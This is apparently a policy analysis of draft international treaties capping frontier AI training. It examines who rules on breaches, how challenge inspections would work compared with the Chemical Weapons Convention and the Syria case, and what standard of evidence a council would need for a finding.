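If an AI board had adopted paragraph 19 in 2026, its inspectors might have been unable to rule out prohibited training at almost any large data centre, including those of states that had followed every rule. The board could then have chosen which states to find against. The IAEA Board's first finding against Iran is a safer model, because it concerned specific things Iran had failed to do. An AI treaty could list such duties in advance (declaring chips, keeping a register of jobs, admitting inspectors and explaining discrepancies), so that states would know how to avoid a finding.

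## Who decides that a party has broken a ban or cap on frontier AI training?

The three full drafts of a treaty capping AI training differ on who decides whether a state has broken the rules. Miotti's 2023 treaty assigns the decision to no one. The ISIA draft assigns it to a majority of its council, and the coalition draft requires the United States and China to decide together, so either can block a finding against itself.

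### Consultation without a judge

Article II of Miotti's proposed treaty would require a government that suspects "an individual or group" of building highly dangerous AI to tell the UN Security Council and investigate credible threats. This provision fits a rogue company better than a rogue state. Article VIII covers suspected breaches of the treaty itself and requires governments to report them, but it does not say to whom. States would probably use the Security Council again, or the hotline between leaders that Article VIII creates.

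If the accused state denies the violation, Article XII requires the two governments to consult and to settle the matter by negotiation or other peaceful means, in line with Article 33 of the UN Charter. Article 33 lists arbitration and judicial settlement among those means, so the case could go to arbitrators or a court. But both governments would have to agree to that, and a state that had trained a prohibited model would be better off continuing to negotiate.

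The UN Security Council is a poor substitute for a judge because the United States or China could veto sanctions or the use of force against itself. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force.

The parties to Miotti's treaty would also meet once a year in Geneva. His summary describes this conference as a way to ensure adequate enforcement, but Article X only has states review how the treaty is working and discuss threats and thresholds. It includes no voting rule and gives the conference no power to rule on one state's conduct. The agency that the parties promise to negotiate might have that power. Under Article VI, it would verify compliance, adjust the thresholds and do its own research on powerful AI. The article does not mention findings of non-compliance, so it gives the negotiators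 no starting point on that question.

There is a case for settling who decides later. Miotti's treaty enters into force 60 days after a second state ratifies it, and states can probably agree on a cap faster than on a court. The NPT also relied on a separate agency, the IAEA. However, *If Anyone Builds It* points out that the IAEA already existed when states negotiated the NPT, whereas AI has no such body. Miotti drew some of his principles from the Chemical Weapons Convention and from another 2023 proposal, a blueprint for a Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, but he did not adopt the Convention's executive council.

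### Fifteen states and a majority vote

The ISIA draft has an executive council of fifteen members, and no member has a veto. The five permanent members of the Security Council hold seats by right, and the conference of all parties elects the other ten for two-year terms.

The draft doesn't make clear how many votes a finding of non-compliance needs. For changes to technical definitions, the council tries for consensus, and after 24 hours a majority of the members "present and voting" is enough. For most other decisions, the draft requires only "a majority". That could mean a majority of all members, which is eight votes, or a majority of those present, which could be as few as six because ten members make a quorum. A state found non-compliant by six votes to four would therefore have grounds to dispute the finding.

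On either reading, the ten elected members could meet without the five permanent members and find a permanent member in breach. The conference considers compliance matters that the council reports to it, but the draft does not explicitly empower it to confirm or overturn a finding.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for the MIRI drafts, gives its full membership a stronger position than the drafts do. The commentary to both drafts mistakenly says that Article XII of the Convention lets the Executive Council recommend remedies such as sanctions. Article XII gives that power to the Conference, which includes all member states and takes the Council's recommendations into account. The MIRI drafts therefore, perhaps unintentionally, give a small council a power that the Convention reserves for the full membership.

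The ISIA draft's article on training provides a second route to a judgment. The agency keeps information about declared training runs confidential unless it determines that a run violates the treaty. It must then give every party enough information "to determine whether a violation occurred". The draft does not specify which part of the agency makes the first determination, though the secretariat would hold the data. Sharing the information with every party makes it hard for the council to suppress a case. It could also lead dozens of governments to announce their own verdicts while the council is still deliberating, and no rule determines which verdict counts.

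### How a complaint proceeds under Article XI

The two MIRI drafts share almost the same procedure for disputes. In the coalition draft, Article XI has four steps:

1. Any party can raise a concern about another party's conduct, including misuse of protective actions (measures, up to military force, that a party may take to stop the development of superintelligence). It notifies that state, the Director-General and the council.
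2. The accused state acknowledges the notice within 36 hours and provides clarification within five days.
3. If this does not resolve the matter, the complaining state can ask the council to help adjudicate. The council shares relevant information, and it can have the technical body compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.
4. If the council determines that there was a violation, it can reprimand the state, require more monitoring or restrictions, require it to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend protective actions.

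The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state ten days to answer a similar request. Scher and colleagues halved that to five because AI moves quickly, and they think even five days may be too long. They hope the procedure is fast enough that worried governments will wait for a ruling before acting to protect themselves. But the council has no deadline of its own, so it could take a year to decide a complaint that the accused state answered on the fifth day.

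Article XI also has no rule for a state that does not answer, and it offers no appeal. The IAEA's Board must give a state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure the Board, but Article XI has no similar requirement. The commentary mentions the International Court of Justice, though the article itself gives the court no role.

These clauses date from November 2025, and the drafters do not seem to have revised them since. The conference version that Scher and colleagues published in July 2026 still describes a coalition led by the United States and China. It omits the appendices, which contain the treaty text, and refers readers to the longer paper for them. MIRI's May 2026 summary also uses the 2025 text as its example.

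Although the complaint procedure is so similar, the institutions behind it are not:

| | ISIA draft | Coalition draft |
|---|---|---|
| Vote needed for a finding | Majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
| Appointing or recalling the Director-General | Two-thirds of the council | Consensus of the council |
| Who pays | All parties, on a scale derived from the UN's | Council members |
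| Approval of a declared run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP | The agency, whose silence for 30 days counts as approval unless it asks for more time | Inspectors from both the United States and China, in writing |
| Who sees the data on declared runs | The agency, and all parties if it determines a violation | The technical body, the United States and China |
| Amending the treaty | All parties, with no objections | The council alone |

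The council in the coalition draft can amend the agreement alone, so the United States and China would write the rules for every party as well as judge whether a party had broken them. Other parties can recommend amendments and, if the council invites them, join its discussions, but they have no vote. Because the council decides by consensus, neither power could dismiss a Director-General who had accused it unless the other agreed. But a Director-General who wanted a second four-year term would need the support of both.

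### Stopping a run without finding a breach

A large data centre could finish a prohibited run in five days, so both MIRI drafts also give technical staff a faster power. If monitoring of a declared run reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the staff can order a pause on one run or a whole class of runs until they consider it safe to continue. The order doesn't require proof that a state broke a rule, and a state can comply without admitting that it did.

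Staff can only monitor runs they know about. Under the coalition draft, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a run above $10^{22}$ FLOP before it starts, so each power can stop the other's project. Once the run has started, stopping it is harder, because each council member can veto the technical body's decisions. If a Chinese model began to show dangerous abilities halfway through training, the technical body could order a pause, but China could veto the order the same day. The draft does not provide for inspectors to withdraw an approval they have given.

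The technical body also decides much of what counts as a violation before any dispute begins. Training runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP may use only methods on a list that it maintains, so a developer could stay well under the compute cap and still break the agreement by using an unlisted technique. It also interprets the boundaries of prohibited research. In an urgent case, the Director-General can change the compute thresholds immediately, and the change lasts thirty days unless the council approves it for longer. Lowering a threshold could make a lawful project unlawful, and neither draft specifies what happens to runs that have already started.

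In both drafts, a party that discovers a training run above the cap must report and halt it, but the technical staff may then approve resuming it. Neither draft specifies if that approval would also settle whether the party had broken the cap.

### When the accused sits on the council

Neither MIRI draft has a recusal clause in its articles on governance, inspections, disputes or protective actions, so an accused council member can vote in its own case.

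Under the ISIA draft, an accused member's vote on its own case would rarely change the result. A finding needs eight votes in favour when all fifteen members vote, and it would still need eight if the accused stood aside and the other fourteen voted. The accused member's vote changes the result only when the others favour a finding by a single vote. For instance, if one other member did not vote and the rest split seven to six in favour, the accused could block the finding by voting against it and creating a tie.

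Under the coalition draft, the United States or China could block a case against itself. If China accused an American laboratory of exceeding the cap, the complaint would go to a council whose only members are those two countries. The council does nothing when its members disagree, so the United States could stop it from ordering documents from the technical body, approving an inspection, making a finding or imposing any measures just by disagreeing.

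Either power could use the same veto to protect an ally, or to protect itself after using force. The council reviews whether protective actions were necessary and proportionate, but a member that had destroyed a rival's data centre on weak evidence could block a finding that it had acted improperly.

The draft requires consensus for the council's "proactive" decisions but does not define the word. China could argue that a ruling on a complaint is reactive and so does not need consensus. It would gain little from this argument, because the draft has no other voting rule for such a case and a council of two would still be split one to one.

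A recusal clause, the natural remedy, would make things worse on a council with only two members. If China accused the United States and the United States had to stand aside, China would be the only judge left. Recusal starts to work with three or more members. Scher and colleagues expect that other states with significant power or leverage over AI may join the council. Unless the voting rule changed, though, each new member would also gain a veto and could block a finding against itself.

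### Do the reasons for the veto hold up?

Scher and colleagues designed the council this way partly because an agreement would achieve little without both the United States and China. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They also argue that powerful states will join only if the agreement suits their security and economic interests, and that a small council can adapt the rules more quickly.

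The United States rejects centralised global governance of AI, so the Senate seems very unlikely to ratify a treaty under which ten elected members of a council could order the country to give up its chips. According to the commentary on the ISIA draft, governments might not find it politically viable to give an international organisation so much authority. The draft illustrates what could work if world leaders had already recognised the danger.

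Still, the United States and China have both accepted more than this before, in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its Executive Council decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, with no vetoes. When the Council votes on whether to stop a challenge inspection (a short-notice inspection of a site that one party suspects), neither the state that requested the inspection nor the state facing it takes part. The MIRI draft borrows challenge inspections from the Convention but leaves out this recusal rule. The precedent is limited, because chemical weapons probably mattered less to either country in the 1990s than frontier AI does now, but it does show that a great power will sometimes agree not to vote on a dispute it is involved in.

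Scher and colleagues cite a weaker precedent for their council, which they say "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors". The Board of Governors belongs to the IAEA, and the NPT has no board of its own. The commentary to the ISIA draft makes the same mistake, although elsewhere it correctly attributes the Board's rules to the IAEA.

The wrong name matters because the comparison with the IAEA does not hold. The IAEA's Board can outvote any of its members, whereas the coalition's council begins with two members who must agree. The missile treaties between Washington and Moscow, in which each side checked the other, are a closer model, and the same commentary cites them for verification.

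The drafters' other reason for the arrangement, also based on that model, is that neither power would have to rely on the council to learn the truth. Under Article X, the United States and China would each run an independent verification effort on top of their existing intelligence work. The technical body would pass everything it collected, unfiltered, to both of them. If China blocked a finding against itself, the United States would still have the evidence. It could also retaliate without a vote, since American inspectors could refuse to approve China's next training runs. That threat might deter cheating better than a finding would, but each side would also be tempted to delay its rival's lawful projects on the pretext of caution.

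Independent verification could put whistleblowers at risk. Article X also requires the technical body to protect their identities and to disclose them only when strictly necessary. But if an American or Chinese engineer reported a hidden data centre in her own country, the no-filtering rule would send her report to the government she had accused. The draft does not specify which rule prevails. Even if her name were removed, the details might identify her.

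It also does little for other states. Only the United States and China have a right to the whole file. A government in Brazil or Japan would learn that one power had accused the other and that the council had made no finding. It could not tell whether the accused state was innocent or had used its veto. It would have to decide whether to join sanctions based on an accusation from the accused state's rival.

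Even the two powers, if they verify separately, may each reach their own conclusion without agreeing on a common finding. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, and note that the United States withdrew in 2019 on the grounds that Russia was not complying. Withdrawal is a much worse remedy in an agreement meant to last for decades and to stop anyone, anywhere, from building superintelligence.

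The case for the veto is therefore strongest when the council is about to act against a great power, such as by taking its chips. It is much weaker when an accused state wants to stop the council from collecting documents. The drafters could keep the veto over actions against a state but remove it for document collection.

The treaty's drafters could go further and let a finding by the coalition's technical body stand unless both the United States and China opposed it. Under a similar rule, members of the World Trade Organization adopt a dispute panel's ruling unless they all agree to reject it. But technical staff would then decide whether a party had broken the rules, and neither power is likely to accept a verdict from them that it cannot overrule on its own.

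A more modest change would be to copy the ISIA draft's rule on declared runs. If the technical body concluded that a run had broken the limits, every party would receive enough information to decide for itself. The accused power could still block a formal finding, but the other governments would have seen the evidence. They might also learn some of the accused power's commercial and military secrets.

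## Who can order an inspection of a suspected secret site?

Rules for declared training runs do not help if a state builds a data centre and tells no one. Arms control uses short-notice challenge inspections for hidden sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request one, and the Executive Council can stop it only by a very large majority. Both MIRI texts say they follow the Convention, but they require a council to vote in favour before inspectors can be sent.

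### From request to report under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The procedure comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. A member that suspects another sends a request, with the information behind its suspicion, to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. The Director-General checks that the request contains the required information and starts preparing a team. The council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which it can do only if three-quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the Convention. That takes 31 of the council's 41 members, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If 11 members abstain, stay away or support the request, the inspection goes ahead.

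The Verification Annex, printed in the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, sets out the next few days almost hour by hour. The accusing state can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspection team arrives. The Director-General gives the location to the accused state and the council at the same time, at least 12 hours before the team arrives, so a friendly council member cannot warn the accused state early which site to clean up.

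Within 12 hours of the inspectors' landing, the accused state must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. It may dispute where the site's boundary lies, but it must bring the team to the perimeter within 36 hours of the landing, and the dispute can last at most another 72 hours. It must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of the landing. Counting the notice period, a state that used every permitted delay could keep them out for five days. While they wait at the perimeter, they can watch the exits and take air and soil samples.

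Once inside, the inspectors work under "managed access", which lets the state cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The state must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hid has nothing to do with the complaint. The inspectors have 84 hours unless the state agrees to more.

The inspectors' final report, due within 30 days, gives the facts and assesses how far the inspected state cooperated. A single government can start this fact-finding, but it cannot decide whether the inspected state broke the Convention. The council considers that question after the report. It also considers whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, in which case the accuser may have to pay part of the cost.

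### The AI drafts turn the vote around

The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), which has not entered into force, has the opposite rule. An inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the council's 51 members vote for it within 96 hours of the request. The two states in the dispute may join the discussion but not vote. Once an inspection has begun, the inspectors send a progress report within 25 days of the council's approval and carry on unless a majority of all members votes to stop them.

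| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty | ISIA draft | Coalition draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the council does nothing | The inspection goes ahead | No inspection | No inspection | No inspection |
| Votes needed | 31 of 41 to stop it | 30 of 51 to approve it | Majority of 15 to approve it | Consensus to approve it, at first the United States and China |
| Can the accused vote? | No | No | Yes, if it is a member | Yes, if it is a member |
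| Time for the council to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours | No limit in the inspection clause | No limit in the inspection clause |
| Access | At most 108 hours after the team lands | Team arrives within six days of the request | Within 24 hours of the council's call | Within 24 hours of the council's call |
| Limit on inspections of one state | None for challenge inspections | Never two at once | 20 a year | 20 a year |

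The commentaries by If Anyone Builds It and by Scher and colleagues both quote the sentence of the Convention that gives each member "the right to request" a challenge inspection. The drafters kept this right but left out the rest of the sentence, which gives the member a right "to have this inspection conducted anywhere without delay".

Suppose a small neighbour of Arland has satellite pictures of a windowless building with a new power line, and asks for an inspection. A third of the council supports the request, a third opposes it, and a third wants to stay out of the dispute. The inspection goes ahead under the Convention, because the opponents have about 14 votes and need 31 to block it. The request fails under the test-ban rule, where the supporters have 17 votes and need 30, and under the ISIA draft, where they have five and need eight unless abstentions lower the number required. Members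 who stay neutral therefore help the accuser under the Convention and the accused under the other two.

Under the coalition draft, the neighbour has to persuade both the United States and China to support an inspection. Either could refuse for reasons unrelated to the building, perhaps because it is allied with Arland or wants a concession from the other first.

Requiring a vote in favour also puts pressure on the accuser to reveal its evidence. Under the test-ban treaty, that evidence can come from an international network of monitoring stations, whose data every member can examine. No comparable network detects hidden training runs, so the evidence would more likely come from an intercepted message or a source inside the building. A small state might not want to share that evidence with fifteen governments, one of which could be the suspect. The Convention also requires the accuser to supply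 its information, but the accuser does not have to persuade a majority.

There is still a case for voting first, because a data centre may hold a company's most valuable models, and a rival could request inspections just to learn about them or interrupt the work. The Convention handles this risk partly by reviewing abuse afterwards, whereas the inspection clauses in the MIRI drafts rely on approval beforehand and have no penalty for a malicious request. Under the Convention, OPCW staff can report doubts about a state to the council, but only a member state can request a challenge inspection. Both AI drafts improve on this by letting the council propose an inspection based on its own staff's analysis, so no government has to make the accusation itself. Those staff could also assess secret evidence without passing all of it to the council.

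Under the ISIA draft, a council member suspected of hiding a site would learn of the inspection request along with the rest of the council. The clause neither withholds the site's location nor sets a deadline for the vote, so the member could delete files during the debate. Its own vote would matter little if approval takes eight votes whether or not it takes part. Under the coalition draft, the member could also refuse the inspection. If Brazil asked for an inspection of a suspected American site, the United States would decide whether the inspection went ahead.

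The drafters could restore the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule without enlarging either council. On a council of fifteen, stopping an inspection would take 12 votes. On a council of two, an inspection would go ahead unless both powers objected, so each could always have a suspected site in the other's territory inspected. The United States and China both accepted such a right when they joined the convention. They may be much less willing to accept it for AI, because the site could contain technology that the accuser wants.

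### Is 24 hours fast enough?

Both AI drafts require the accused state to grant access within 24 hours of the council's call for an inspection. The Convention allows five days, but the drafts' 24 hours begin only after the council votes. During those hours, officials may watch the site and inspect any people or vehicles leaving it. The Convention exempts departing people and private passenger cars from inspection.

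These rules would probably stop an operator from removing thousands of chips. But a trained model is a set of files, which the operator could send abroad over a network or delete well within a day. The clause does not mention network connections. A better version would require the state to preserve all storage and cut outside connections as soon as it received notice, although the operator could still disobey before inspectors arrived.

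The rules on managed access would also need rewriting. At a chemical plant, logging off the computers may protect trade secrets while leaving the tanks and pipes open to inspection. In a data centre, it could hide what the inspectors came to check. The AI drafts require inspectors to take "absolute care" with sensitive information, but do not specify which files or machines a state may keep from them.

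A state could also delay an inspection by objecting to the inspectors. Both drafts require the inspected party and the party that called for the inspection to approve the team, and the central body must work with parties to keep lists of approved inspectors. Neither draft stops a state from withdrawing its approval once it knows that a team is coming. The Convention prevents this by having members accept or reject inspectors in advance. A later objection takes 30 days to have effect, and a state that has received notice of an inspection cannot seek to remove anyone from that team. The Convention also excludes nationals of the accuser and the accused from the team, and lets the accuser send an observer if the accused agrees.

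The approval rule is also unclear about who gives the second approval when the council acts on its staff's analysis, because no party has called for the inspection in that case.

The limit of 20 inspections a year may come from the wrong part of the Convention. The Convention has no yearly limit on challenge inspections. Part IX of its Verification Annex sets a limit of 20 for certain routine visits to industrial plants, and the commentaries to both AI drafts cite "Part IX" as their model for challenge inspections when they mean Article IX.

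The same limit would apply to a country with hundreds of large data centres and to one with two. The ISIA council can change the limit by majority vote, but the coalition council needs consensus, so the United States or China could block a twenty-first visit to its own territory. A limit would be more useful alongside the voting rule in the chemical weapons treaty, where it would stop a rival from demanding inspections every week. When a council must already vote for an inspection before it can happen, the limit mostly protects the accused state.

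### What states did about Syria

Scher and colleagues call challenge inspections "a critical function", because without a credible threat of detection each party may fear that its rivals will cheat. Gade (2013), a former OPCW chief inspector, considers them the most significant aspect of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Yet as far as is publicly known, no state has requested one since the Convention took effect in 1997. The threat of an inspection did not deter Syria from cheating. It may have deterred other cheating, but that would be hard to observe.

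Syria joined the Convention in 2013 under American and Russian pressure, after a suspected sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,000 people. It gave up its declared arsenal and so avoided Western military strikes. According to The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026), international investigators later concluded that Bashar al-Assad's government had concealed parts of the programme and repeatedly obstructed inspections. The concealed parts included stockpiles of toxic munitions, according to i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. Negotiators had written Article IX to deal with this kind of situation.

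Governments used special missions in Syria instead. The OPCW's Director-General set up a Fact-Finding Mission, which could establish whether chemical weapons had been used but had no mandate to say who used them. An investigation under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention examines whether a state party has used them, as the International Peace Institute (2017) explains, so members already had a procedure that could have found Syria responsible. A joint team from the United Nations and the OPCW had a mandate to identify those responsible until Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council in 2017. The following year, the Convention's members voted to give that task to the OPCW's own staff, and the Director-General created the Investigation and Identification Team.

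In 2020 the team concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on the village of Latamenah in 2017. The Executive Council told Syria how to put matters right, but Syria did not comply. In April 2021 the conference of all members suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for election to the council and to hold office. The vote was 87 to 15 with 34 abstentions, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Russia and China voted against, but neither had a veto there. It was the first suspension in the organisation's history, according to Quinn and Masterson's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (2021).

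Members later voted for export controls to keep certain chemicals and equipment from reaching Syria, on the grounds that the country had caused "serious damage" to the Convention's purpose (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Watchdog Votes to Curb Chemical Exports to Syria*).

The penalties may have added to Syria's isolation, but there is little sign that they got inspectors into the hidden sites. Access improved after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government let inspectors establish a permanent presence, visit suspected sites and interview witnesses. In November 2025 the conference authorised the council to restore Syria's rights (OPCW, 2025), and the council did so by consensus on 9 July 2026, according to DW.

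Members of an AI body that relied on challenge inspections might be just as reluctant to request them. An accuser risks retaliation, reveals some of its intelligence and looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. If governments would not use a nearly automatic right against Syria, they seem unlikely to seek a majority vote against China or the United States. Fear of superintelligence might make them bolder, since a hidden project could threaten every state, but it would be safer not to depend on that. A treaty could require yearly visits to randomly selected undeclared buildings with large power supplies, so that a visit would no longer imply an accusation.

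An AI body would also find it harder to manage without site access than chemical weapons investigators do. Investigators of a chemical attack can interview survivors, visit hospitals and refugee camps, and test blood, soil and fragments of munitions. A secret training run injures no one, so investigators shut out of a data centre would have to work from power use, chip sales, intelligence and whistleblowers, which might not be enough to establish what the chips had been used for.

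They would also have less time. Four years passed between the attacks on Latamenah and the suspension. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of algorithmic progress that implies the computation needed for a given AI ability would fall about eightyfold in that time. By the time members punished the first state, many other states might be able to train the same model with far fewer chips.

An AI treaty could copy one advantage of the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members could vote for a replacement in their own conference when Russia blocked the joint team at the Security Council. The ISIA draft also has a conference of all parties, which sets overall policy and might be able to do the same. The coalition draft has none. If the United States or China blocked an inspection, other governments could still form their own team, but the accused state would have no duty to let it in.

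## How much evidence is enough for a finding?

Both MIRI drafts set a test for ordering an inspection and another for using force, but neither sets one for the step in between, when the council decides whether inspectors have found enough evidence to conclude that a state has broken the treaty.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Much of the evidence would come from the state under suspicion. Both drafts give a state 120 days to hand over a register of its chip clusters, which it must update every 90 days. Before any training run above $10^{22}$ FLOP, the state must also submit the training code and an estimate of the total operations. Technical staff would compare these declarations with evidence from inspectors, sensors and informants.

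Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, sort the possible checks into six layers: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They point out that a cheating state would choose the route least likely to be detected, so close monitoring of declared data centres achieves little if nobody is looking for hidden ones. The table combines their assessment with that of Scher and Thiergart.

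| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and chip registers | What the state claims | The state may leave things out | Available now |
| Inspectors' counts and cameras | Whether declared chips are still there | They do not reveal what the chips compute | Available now |
| Logs made by the chips | What each chip ran, with the smallest margin of error | A supplier or owner may have tampered with the chip | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
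| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared job | Both sides must trust the device | One related design could take under two years to build and test |
| Reruns of declared jobs | Whether a job gives the declared result | They miss undeclared jobs | Needs a computing site that both sides trust |
| Power data | Roughly how hard the chips worked | Small jobs can hide in the margin of error | Unsolved technical problems |
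| Interviews and whistleblowers | What people did, knew and intended | People may lie or stay loyal | Available now |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret orders | Other states cannot easily check it | Available now |

Testimony is among the few kinds of evidence that are ready to use. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. How well they work probably depends on the violation. A hidden data centre needs builders, chip and power suppliers, and finance and legal staff, any of whom might talk, whereas a secret computing job in a declared data centre involves fewer people. Rewards would encourage people to come forward, but also to invent allegations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when other evidence confirms the story. They also describe a direct check on declarations,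 in which an employee uses a computer to read those about her own work while a representative of each side supervises without seeing the screen.

Technical evidence can make an honest operator look guilty. If inspectors rerun a declared job, the result may differ slightly from the original because chips round numbers as they add them, and the rounding depends on the order of addition. Some models also process a request differently depending on which other requests are batched with it. Baker and colleagues identify six causes of these mismatches and think each has a fairly simple fix, such as recording the random settings or keeping requests in the same batches. But the operator has to take these steps when the job first runs, so a mismatch is strong evidence only if the treaty required them in advance.

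The records may not last long enough, either. Reruns need stored training data or user requests, which can include medical files and state secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators might protect this data by keeping it for only a few days, especially when checks find nothing wrong. The MIRI drafts give an accused state five days to answer a complaint, so the operator could lawfully delete the best evidence before the state replies.

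The cap in the drafts is also low compared with the scale of training these methods were built to check. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to oversee thousands of chips working for several months, and warn that methods based on sampling may struggle to tell small violations from statistical noise. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months at 40% of peak speed perform about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, four times the cap. Some of the technical checks could therefore be unable to establish reliably that a run just above the cap broke the rules.

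An agency would depend heavily on governments for evidence about hidden sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be very difficult to find. According to AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, national governments would probably keep control of satellites and signals interception, along with some monitoring of power use and chip movements. It also reports that inspectors from treaty institutions use remote monitoring eight to nine times as much as states that inspect each other. An AI agency might therefore know a lot about declared data centres but have to rely on what a government told it about undeclared ones. If that government refused to reveal how it intercepted a message, the council could not easily tell whether the message was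 genuine.

### Two tests, and none for the finding

Under the coalition draft, a challenge inspection requires "credible information about dangerous AI activities". Protective action requires "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is carrying out, or is about to carry out, activities aimed at superintelligence. The ISIA draft in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies) has the same two tests. Neither draft defines "credible" or explains whether "evidence" has to be stronger than "information".

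Under Article XI of both drafts, a finding requires only that the council "determines" there was a violation. The article does not specify how sure the council must be, which side has to prove its case, or whether the council must give reasons. One member could vote for a finding because a breach seems more likely than not, while another requires near certainty. The council might refuse to reprimand a state even when the evidence would have allowed any other party to attack that state's data centre.

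The MIRI drafts also set no minimum for how serious a breach must be, so the council could order a state to give up chips for submitting a register late. The Chemical Weapons Convention does have such a test, which If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies quotes in its commentary on Article XI. Under that test, collective measures such as sanctions depend on whether prohibited activities may cause "serious damage to the object and purpose" of the treaty. A council could apply it even when nobody disputes the facts.

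### Why one alarm is rarely enough

Suppose that a monitoring system catches 90% of prohibited runs in a year and wrongly flags 1% of honest data centres, and that one data centre in a thousand is cheating. These numbers are invented, but the calculation works for any others:

$$\text{odds after an alarm} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{chance of an alarm if guilty}}{\text{chance of an alarm if innocent}}$$

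In this example, an alarm raises the odds of a violation from 1:999 to about 90:999, a probability of 8%. That is a good reason to send inspectors, but not to condemn a state. If a second system with the same accuracy also raises an alarm, the probability rises to 89%, and a third takes it above 99%.

Two alarms are much stronger evidence than one only if the systems behind them fail independently. If one dishonest technician maintains both the power meter and the network tap, the second alarm may add little. The same is true if both alarms come from comparing accurate readings with one badly kept log. A council would therefore need to know where each piece of evidence came from, which is hardest when a government supplies it in secret.

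Other international bodies have used different standards of proof. The OPCW team that attributed the Latamenah attacks to Syria asked whether there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syria was responsible. This test is common in international fact-finding and is lower than the one criminal courts apply. The International Court of Justice has required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges as grave as genocide. But in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, it accepted that a state may rely more freely on indirect evidence when its opponent controls the territory where the proof would be. An AI treaty could use the same reasoning, because the accused state usually controls the data centre, the logs and the staff. The IAEA's "not able to verify" ground requires even less, since the Board does not have to conclude that the state did anything wrong.

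How strict the standard should be depends on which mistake would be worse. If a council wants to keep the expected harm as low as possible, it should find a breach when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{wrong}}}{C_{\text{wrong}} + C_{\text{missed}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of a breach, $C_{\text{wrong}}$ the harm from condemning an innocent state and $C_{\text{missed}}$ the harm from missing a guilty one. Someone who considers a missed breach 99 times as harmful would act at 1%. Scher and colleagues regard even a 10% chance of human extinction as unacceptable, and people who share their view have a reason to want a very low standard. But at 1%, the single alarm in the example would be enough, and the council would condemn about eleven honest data centres for every guilty one. States that do not share the drafters' fears would be unlikely to stay in a treaty like that.

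The drafts partly avoid this problem by letting technical staff take precautions without a finding. Under Article VII, if the staff cannot get "sufficient assurance" that hardware is not doing prohibited work, its owner must turn it off, and inspectors or other approved methods must confirm that it stays off. Because this doesn't require accusing the state of anything, the council could save findings for stronger evidence. But while verification methods are immature, data centres that follow the rules would also have to shut down. The staff also cannot use the clause on hardware they have not found, and in the coalition draft either the United States or China can veto their decision.

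### What the drafts presume about motive

Under Article II(2)(a) of the coalition draft, unauthorised development beyond the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The ISIA draft uses the same words. This presumption matters for Article I, which forbids seeking to develop superintelligence, and above all for Article XII, which allows protective action only against activities *aimed at* superintelligence. A government that wants to act can then establish the aim with credible evidence of an unauthorised run above the limit, and doesn't need evidence of what the developers were trying to build. Enforcing the cap doesn't require the presumption, because Article IV bans runs above the limit whatever they are for.

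The rule contains no "unless", so a state apparently could not rebut it by showing that its scientists only wanted to build a better translation tool. It could still argue that the rule does not apply, for example because the chips were running a weather model rather than training AI, the run stayed under the limit, or the technical body had authorised it. In the invented Arland case, the badly kept log would make it hard to prove that the chips were running a weather model. Neither draft specifies whether Arland would have to prove this or its accuser would have to disprove it.

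It is also unclear whether "the limits" include the $10^{22}$ reporting threshold as well as the cap. If they do, a university that forgot to report a run of $2 \times 10^{22}$ would be treated as trying to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues have a reason to be strict, because they want the agreement to prevent superintelligence "from being made accidentally", which could happen even if a developer's plans were harmless. That risk justifies stopping the training run regardless of motive. It is a weaker reason to presume a motive the developer may not have had, especially when the presumption can help justify an attack. The drafters could keep the ban absolute and let a state rebut the presumption by handing over the code, the data and the trained model.

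### A run that goes over the limit

Neither draft has a general rule on honest mistakes, though a few clauses refer to intent. States may not use "deliberate concealment measures" against other states' satellites, or split up chip clusters "to evade" the duty to declare them. Each state must also provide a secure way to report "inadvertent discoveries" in restricted research. The training cap doesn't mention intent. Miotti's treaty has no judge, so governments in a dispute would have to settle between themselves whether a mistake was honest.

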